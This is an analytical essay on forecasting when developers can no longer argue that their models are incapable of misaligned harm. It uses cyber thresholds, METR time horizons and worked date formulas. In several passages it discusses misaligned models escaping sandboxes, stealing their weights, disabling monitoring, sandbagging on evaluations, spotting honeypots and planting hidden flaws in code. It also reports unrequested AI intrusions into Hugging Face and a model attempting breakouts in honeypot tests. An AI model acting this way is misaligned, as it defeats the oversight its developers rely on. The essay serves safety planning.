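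OpenAI had direct evidence this time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, a widely used program for running web code. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system.

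The move from "cannot rule out" to "meets" took 25 days. An evaluator can check on a computer whether an exploit works. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in a laboratory, and published about six months after the last session. The delay between a precautionary date and a confirmed one therefore depends heavily on the kind of harm, so the delay from biology may not apply to misalignment.

### What a misaligned model has to do for itself

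The Preparedness Framework treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate sources of harm. For a misaligned model, it lets a developer claim "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which is an inability argument. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the post *ChatGPT Agent* criticized the company for saying nothing about misalignment and seemingly not measuring autonomy, apparently the most relevant ability by OpenAI's own account. The July 2025 rating of ChatGPT agent therefore contains almost no information about a model acting alone.

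Anthropic also treated the two questions separately. In the post introducing the pilot sabotage report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with human misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help with weapons, but in October it still relied partly on the model's inability to carry out complex sabotage. In August 2026, fifteen months after the weapons decision, it was still arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

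Some of that gap comes from different standards of proof. Anthropic had to act on weapons unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, but it claims only that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely". If it had applied the weapons standard to covert capabilities too, it might have dropped that claim sooner, perhaps when Mythos Preview began to succeed at hidden side tasks.

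The rest of the gap arises because a misaligned model has to supply the intent, make the plan and correct its mistakes itself, whereas a person does these things when misusing a model. The need for intent doesn't change the date when inability arguments stop working, because those arguments already assume the worst about the model's aims. But the model also needs to be able to plan and correct its mistakes, which makes that date later.

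Suppose a plan has ten steps, the model gets each step wrong one time in five, and a person working with it catches half of the mistakes. Together they get through all ten steps 35% of the time, compared with 11% for the model alone. The model would have to halve its error rate to do as well without the person. METR found that Anthropic's best models could barely tell good plans for evading monitoring from bad ones, which suggests that planning was still a real limit in early 2026.

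The effect may be smaller for novices, who are less able to correct a model's mistakes. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the knowledge to recognise such errors. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought the real danger would come from a resourceful and persistent novice. Such a novice contributes mostly persistence and physical labour. An agent working on a computer doesn't need the physical labour, and it can keep trying until someone stops it.

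A misaligned model also has to escape its developer's notice. A malicious customer has to avoid the developer's misuse monitoring, but does most of the work in a laboratory or on a computer that the developer never sees. A model inside the company works on machines where the developer can record every command and read its reasoning. Anthropic therefore assesses abilities such as opaque reasoning and secret keeping when it considers misalignment. A model needs neither ability to give a novice laboratory advice. The need to avoid notice makes the misalignment date later for any harm that takes weeks of concealment. It makes little difference for a single act that is over before anyone reads the logs, or at a company that doesn't monitor its models.

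### What a model inside the company already has

OpenAI's cyber thresholds measure success against well-defended targets, and a malicious customer has to get past those defences from outside. A model that writes its developer's code may already have passwords, access to internal systems and the trust of the staff. It can do damage with less skill, so its developer loses the argument that it is incapable of harm earlier than a misuse threshold would suggest. The Preparedness Framework allows for this at the High level in cybersecurity. It warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks", and requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The High level in biology has no such requirement of its own, because privileged access to a software company is little help to someone who needs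 a laboratory.

Models are also in use earlier than misuse dates suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their decisions on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex at launch, because customers could not misuse the models before then. But employees can work with a model for months before launch. OpenAI made an exception with Astra, announcing its decision in August while the model was still in development and applying it to internal work. That makes Astra a better precedent for misalignment.

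A developer can also run many copies of a model, whereas each novice in the trial worked alone for four hours a day. This again makes the date **earlier**. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, 50 copies have a 92% chance of at least one success. The true figure would be lower because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and dozens of failed attempts might also alert somebody. But agents can share what they learn, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face, so that some copies' failures help the others. A malicious customer could run many copies too, but would have to pay for them and instruct them.

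### Tests, stakes and the kind of evidence

A misaligned model may deliberately underperform on tests, even if developers test a version trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. The Preparedness Framework lists such sandbagging as a subject for research and suggests using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model could have scored if it had tried. A higher bound reaches the threshold sooner, so sandbagging means that tests stop supporting an inability argument earlier. This effect grows as models learn to recognise tests, but it does not change when the model gains the ability.

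A misaligned model may also cause more harm than a person misusing one. OpenAI defines severe harm the same way for both, as thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a model that escaped human control could do much more than that. Larger harms generally require more capable models, so developers could argue until a later date that their models are incapable of them. But larger harms also justify accepting less risk that the argument is wrong, which makes the date earlier.

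Suppose a forecaster's estimate of when the dangerous ability will arrive is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of six months. A developer that accepts a 10% chance that the ability has already arrived has to stop making the inability argument about eight months before the central estimate. One that accepts only 1%, because the harm would be larger, has to stop about fourteen months before it. But if the larger harm also takes six more months of progress to become possible, the two effects cancel out. The effect on the date is therefore unclear until the developer specifies both the harm and the risk it will accept.

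Finally, the two kinds of evidence measure different things. Uplift compares a person who has a model with one who does not, while an inability argument about misalignment depends on what the model can do unaided, and neither can be calculated from the other. In the cell-growing task, 55% of the people without models succeeded. Even a perfect assistant could have made success only 1.8 times as likely, so a small uplift there would not rule out an excellent model. Conversely, a model that supplies one fact a novice could not have found elsewhere might provide large uplift and still be unable to do the task alone. The effect of this difference on the date is also unclear, and it can go in either direction for the same model.

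The Critical thresholds are closer to what a forecaster of misalignment needs. In biology, one way for a model to reach Critical is to use connected laboratory equipment to produce a threat from start to finish without human intervention. The cyber definition also describes a model acting without human intervention. A date for Critical therefore shows more about what a model can do alone than a date for High, which mainly shows when a model might help people.

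### Whether the cyber dates carry over

Cyber skill is the misuse capability most likely to matter for misalignment, because a model could use it to break out of a restricted environment, steal its own weights or disable its monitoring. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it has to protect against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions, and that the second danger also applies during internal development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra's possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face attack as evidence that developing and testing models internally is becoming riskier.

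The evidence also covers what Astra can do without human help, so nobody has to estimate how much a human contributed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI no longer argues that Astra is incapable of serious cyber harm, and relies on alignment and monitoring instead. It built honeypot tests from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. This is evidence about what Astra chooses to do, and it is weaker if Astra could tell that the tests were honeypots, as METR found recent models increasingly can.

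There are good reasons to think the Critical date is too early. In the tests OpenAI describes, Astra attacks software while no security team is looking for an intruder. A model that can write an exploit may still use it clumsily and get caught. In early 2026, METR found that agents were strong at finding flaws but much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. When several abilities are all needed, the date depends on the last to arrive, and cyber skill seems to be arriving before the others. OpenAI also obtained some of Astra's results using the access it gives approved defenders, which the ordinary version of the model does not have.

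There is also evidence that the Critical date is too late. AI agents broke into Hugging Face seven weeks before OpenAI declared any model Critical. Astra was not involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took a small part, was rated only High. The attack shows that models can carry out serious intrusions that nobody asked for without meeting the Critical definition, especially when many of them work together. It does not show that a High model could cause a catastrophe, because the damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

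OpenAI's dates give a usable range for harms done by breaking into computers quickly and openly. Its inability argument became doubtful on 5 February 2026 and clearly no longer held by 1 September. The range applies to OpenAI's models, and other developers may have reached the same point earlier or later.

The end date for covert sabotage could fall before or after the cyber dates. Breaking through a developer's defences and then staying hidden for months takes stealth as well as cyber skill, so the end date for that kind of sabotage may come well after September 2026. But a model could plant a flaw in code its developer has asked it to write without breaking into anything or ever reaching High.

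## How the dates are calculated and how uncertain they are

OpenAI could date the end of its cyber inability argument because Astra's attacks worked in its own tests. A developer that wants to know earlier has to extrapolate from what models can do now. Forecasters have often used time horizons for this, because anything that doubles at a steady rate gives a date by simple arithmetic:

end date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold horizon ÷ current horizon)

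The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the current model and the threshold. The starting date is the only documented input, and even that depends on whether a forecaster counts from the model's first use inside the company or from its release.

### From 12 hours to a working month

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. If the threshold is 167 hours, a working month, it is 3.8 doublings away (log₂(167 ÷ 12)). METR published three doubling times in January 2026, and each gives a different date for reaching the threshold.

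| Doubling time | Models it covers | Time for 3.8 doublings | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | 338 days | January 2027 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 498 days | June 2027 |
| 196 days | since 2019 | 745 days | February 2028 |

The 167 hours are only an example, since METR never said what horizon would be dangerous.

The doubling times differ because progress has sped up. A forecaster who counts only recent models gets closer to the current rate but has fewer models to estimate it from. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, it is 165 days on METR's older task suite and 131 days on the enlarged one. The enlarged suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In the example, this moves the end date from October 2027 to June 2027,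 although the models are the same.

The middle figure has the most support. Its confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days, and other forecasters have arrived at similar numbers. In April, for example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI progress scenario *AI 2027*, cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Changing one input at a time

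The next table starts from the June 2027 date and changes one input in each row. The doubling time is 131 days unless the row changes it.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | End date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 40 hours, or of 2,000 hours (a working year) | 1.7 or 7.4 | September 2026 or September 2028 | 24 months |
| Current horizon of 66 hours, or of 5 hours | 1.3 or 5.1 | July 2026 or November 2027 | 16 months |
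| 80% success on month-long tasks, instead of 50% | 7.2 | August 2028 | 14 months later |
| Doubling time of 89 days, or of 196 days | 3.8 | January 2027 or February 2028 | 13 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, or 10% longer, than the last | 3.8 | April or August 2027 | 5 months |

The order depends on the ranges, and the range for the threshold is a judgement, though not an excessively wide one. In its April update, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the 80% horizon needed for a fully automated programmer from three years to one. That change alone equals 1.6 doublings, or about seven months at 131 days per doubling. By August, the project thought it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Better tests of models would not settle the threshold, because it depends on what the harm requires.

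The required success rate is part of the threshold. Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, so a harm that requires a model to succeed at month-long work 80% of the time is much further off than one that requires it to succeed half the time.

The effect of these errors also depends on how far away the threshold is. If the current horizon or the threshold is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, however distant it is. An error in the doubling time, however, is multiplied by the number of doublings still to come. Using a doubling time of 196 days instead of 89 moves the date by six months for the 40-hour threshold and by 26 months for the 2,000-hour threshold. Errors in the current horizon or the threshold are therefore the main concern only when the threshold is near.

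### Errors in the measured horizon

The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, which is about the distance between the model and the threshold. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined the sources of this kind of uncertainty.

METR considers the choice of tasks in its suite the most important source of uncertainty. That choice often changes a model's time horizon by a factor of two in either direction. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one more or one fewer task might have put Opus 4.6's horizon at 8 or 20 hours. Those two horizons give dates almost six months apart.

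**The shape of the curve.** METR's curve assumes near-certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. After METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, so they bring the June 2027 and August 2028 dates closer together.

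About 15% of the tasks are public. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did very well on five public research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised those five.

METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long people would take on the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Its estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone.

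If the example starts from a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, its end date is November 2027 instead of June. METR stresses that the correction is uncertain. In its simulations, adding a similar amount of noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Still, most of the alternatives METR tried lower the newest models' horizons, which is a reason to place the central date somewhat later than June.

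A forecaster can reduce the error by fitting a line through all the models instead of starting from one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4. Starting from that model in November 2025 gives September 2027. The current record holder is a poor starting point because a model is more likely to hold the record if its score is too high by chance. A line through all the models would still include errors that they share, such as a wrong time estimate for a task that every model attempted.

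### Growth that speeds up or slows down

If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

first doubling time × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

Setting r to 0.9 or 1.1 moves the month-long threshold only about two months earlier or later, but it moves the year-long threshold from September 2028 to January 2028 or October 2029. Slight curvature in the trend has little effect on forecasts of the next few doublings but a large effect on forecasts of distant milestones. Kwa found an extreme case in the AI Futures Project's model. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that controls whether growth in time horizons speeds up could move that model's date for automated programming from 2028 to 2049.

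Past data cannot establish the shape of the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, including METR's horizons. It fitted each curve to data up to a cut-off date, tested how well the curve predicted later results, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for models trained to reason at length before answering. Several curves that keep bending upwards did almost as well.

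If the trend is two straight lines, a new training method raised the rate once, and the formula works at the new rate. If it is a curve that keeps bending upwards, every date from the formula is too late. Epoch AI compared predictions up to 12 months ahead and chose six months as its main test. The month-long threshold was 16 months away when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so even a curve that had passed this test would be unproven that far ahead.

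The fourth measure, a set of machine learning puzzles that models get five attempts to solve without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained models for these conditions, and warns that progress on tasks that are hard to check automatically may not have sped up either. A developer whose argument depends on a model's lack of judgement or stealth therefore cannot assume that those abilities are doubling every four months.

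If the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic also applied to horizons, the example's end date would be much earlier, in August 2026. This comes from dividing the 89-day doubling time by 1.9, which gives 47 days. The 89-day figure is the natural one to adjust because METR's baseline for the acceleration estimate began in March 2024. Todd found that horizons correlate fairly well with Anthropic's benchmark index, but nobody has shown that the two speed up in proportion. METR could not have checked the August date, since it considered horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

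### Why several abilities need more than one date

A time horizon measures one ability, or one bundle of closely related abilities. If a harm also requires concealment, the formula gives a date for only one of the required abilities, and the inability argument holds until models have all of them. METR found agents much weaker at stealth than at software tasks in early 2026. For a long covert campaign, the formula's date is therefore best treated as the earliest plausible one, provided that the threshold is right. That date may be too late for a single flaw planted in code, which may not require a long horizon.

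Uncertainty about the date for each ability also affects the date for having all of them. Suppose a harm requires three abilities, and a forecaster's central date for each is mid-June 2027, with a standard deviation of six months. If the three dates are independent, at least one ability will probably arrive after mid-June, so the central date for having all three is November 2027. If the dates depend entirely on the same underlying progress, the central date stays in mid-June.

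The difference is larger for a developer that will accept only a 10% chance that all three abilities have already arrived. It has to stop making the argument around the beginning of June 2027 if the dates are independent, but in late October 2026, seven months earlier, if they are fully correlated. Treating correlated dates as independent would therefore lead such a developer to keep making the argument for too long.

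Some correlation between the dates is unavoidable, because forecasters often calculate them all from the same growth rate, and a rate that is too slow makes every date too late. Forecasters usually handle this by simulating many possible futures, each with one growth rate for all the abilities. In each simulated future, a route to the harm opens when the last ability it requires arrives, and the end date is when the first route opens. The spread of end dates across the simulations shows how uncertain the forecast is.

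### What published forecasts predict

Few published forecasts are about inability arguments. Most give dates for the automation of AI research, and they define that automation differently.

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The formula gives a later date on similar inputs. Starting from Opus 4.6 and doubling every 4.25 months, the 80% horizon would reach one working year in late 2029. Much of the difference is presumably because the group allows for growth to speed up.

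In August the group added two methods that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

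This avoids the question of which horizon counts as the threshold, but the current value is harder to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if it starts from that value. It gives mid-2027 if it starts from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview and uses a doubling time of 3.5 months. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

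Kwa built his model in about 15 hours as a simpler alternative, with eight parameters instead of 33. Its two equations are

growth of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective computing power (C × S) at which AI can do half of those tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The model divides labour by 1 − f because people concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do. Better software automates more tasks, which frees people to improve the software faster. The constants α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, β sets how quickly further improvements get harder, and v sets how quickly better models automate more work.

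Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. His median date for AI doing 99% of them is 2032. He intentionally made the model cautious by assuming that AI never automates everything and that progress in one task cannot make up for a bottleneck in another. The date depends most on β and v. He thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

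An inability argument would fail well before AI automates 99% of researchers' tasks. METR's threshold in November 2025 was AI making researchers ten times as fast, which in Kwa's model means automating 90% of their tasks. On his S-shaped curve, 90% is slightly less than halfway from 50% to 99%, so if effective computing power grew at a steady rate, models would cross the threshold around 2029.

The largest revision came after METR's study of Anthropic. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz reproduces a similar forecast by Todd, who extrapolated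 Anthropic's figures on research led by Claude and found it plausible that research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

These revisions are less independent than they look, because Lifland and colleagues relied on METR's estimate of the acceleration and on its very uncertain guess about how much of it AI had caused. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion. They also assumed that nobody would substantially slow AI development on purpose. If companies paused more often, the forecast date would be later and an inability argument could last longer.

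Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws the opposite conclusion from the gap between agents' time horizons on benchmarks and their real work inside OpenAI and Google. If he is right, the Superhuman AI Researcher is much further off than 2027.

### How earlier forecasts fared

METR's first forecast now looks too late. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that METR expected a 167-hour horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. At the time, METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since, doubling every three and a half months. The latest of the three dates in the example, February 2028, is earlier than METR's original range.

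The formula does well, at least in hindsight, at predicting when models would reach the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the three doubling times predict that a model would reach the 16-hour limit between mid-March and late April 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and METR published its measurement of "at least 16 hours" a month later. This was a much easier forecast than one about danger, because the threshold was less than half a doubling away and everyone could agree on what it was.

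Predicting that model's exact score was harder. Todd used Anthropic's benchmark index to estimate a horizon for Mythos Preview of around 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. METR's 80% figure was about 4 hours, but this doesn't show that Todd was wrong, because METR had tested an early version. Alexander Barry, who has analysed METR's data, describes that version as notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April.

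The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and concluded in August that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The prediction for early 2026, under the heading "Coding Automation", held up well. The prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by the middle of the year did not hold up, and the public paid less attention to AI than the scenario had assumed. The group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder. Lifland chose 2030 instead to allow for unknown mistakes, and in August he thought his own date looked better.

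Three months later he and his colleagues wrote that acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. In August it had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. A single outside study changed their assessment, which suggests that people outside the companies knew little about how fast the companies' research was moving.

Past forecasts have been both too early and too late, so a forecaster cannot correct for the errors by always moving the date one way. METR's original forecast of time horizons now looks too late. Forecasts of AI's effect on companies' work were too early until last autumn, when METR's study made the pattern less clear. Kwa could not test his model on past data because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

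### From the calculated date to the date that counts

The formula gives the date when a released model reaches the threshold. A developer has to act earlier for three reasons, and their effects add up.

**Unreleased models.** The AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it and fifteen weeks before the company launched Mythos 5 in June. If time horizons double every 131 days, fifteen weeks is 0.8 of a doubling, so a company selling a model with a 12-hour horizon might already be using one with a horizon of about 21 hours. Outside forecasters also have less information than the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

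**Time between tests.** An ability that a model gains the day after a test can go unnoticed until the next one. The evidence in Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports ended 141 days apart. METR's published figures also lag model releases, by fifteen days for Opus 4.6 and a month for Mythos Preview, and METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models.

**Preparation.** The safeguards that replace the inability argument have to be ready by the time it ends.

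In the worked example, the calculated date is 17 June 2027. If the company starts using a model internally fifteen weeks before release, tests every 141 days and needs three months to prepare, subtracting all three periods in full gives 16 July 2026. That is eleven months earlier, and only five months after the release of Opus 4.6.

The company could shorten this period by testing more often, since the 141 days are the longest part. It could also prepare the safeguards before it knows whether it needs them, as Anthropic did in 2025 for those against biological weapons. Neither step removes the uncertainty about the June date, which could be five months too late because of the error in the doubling time alone.
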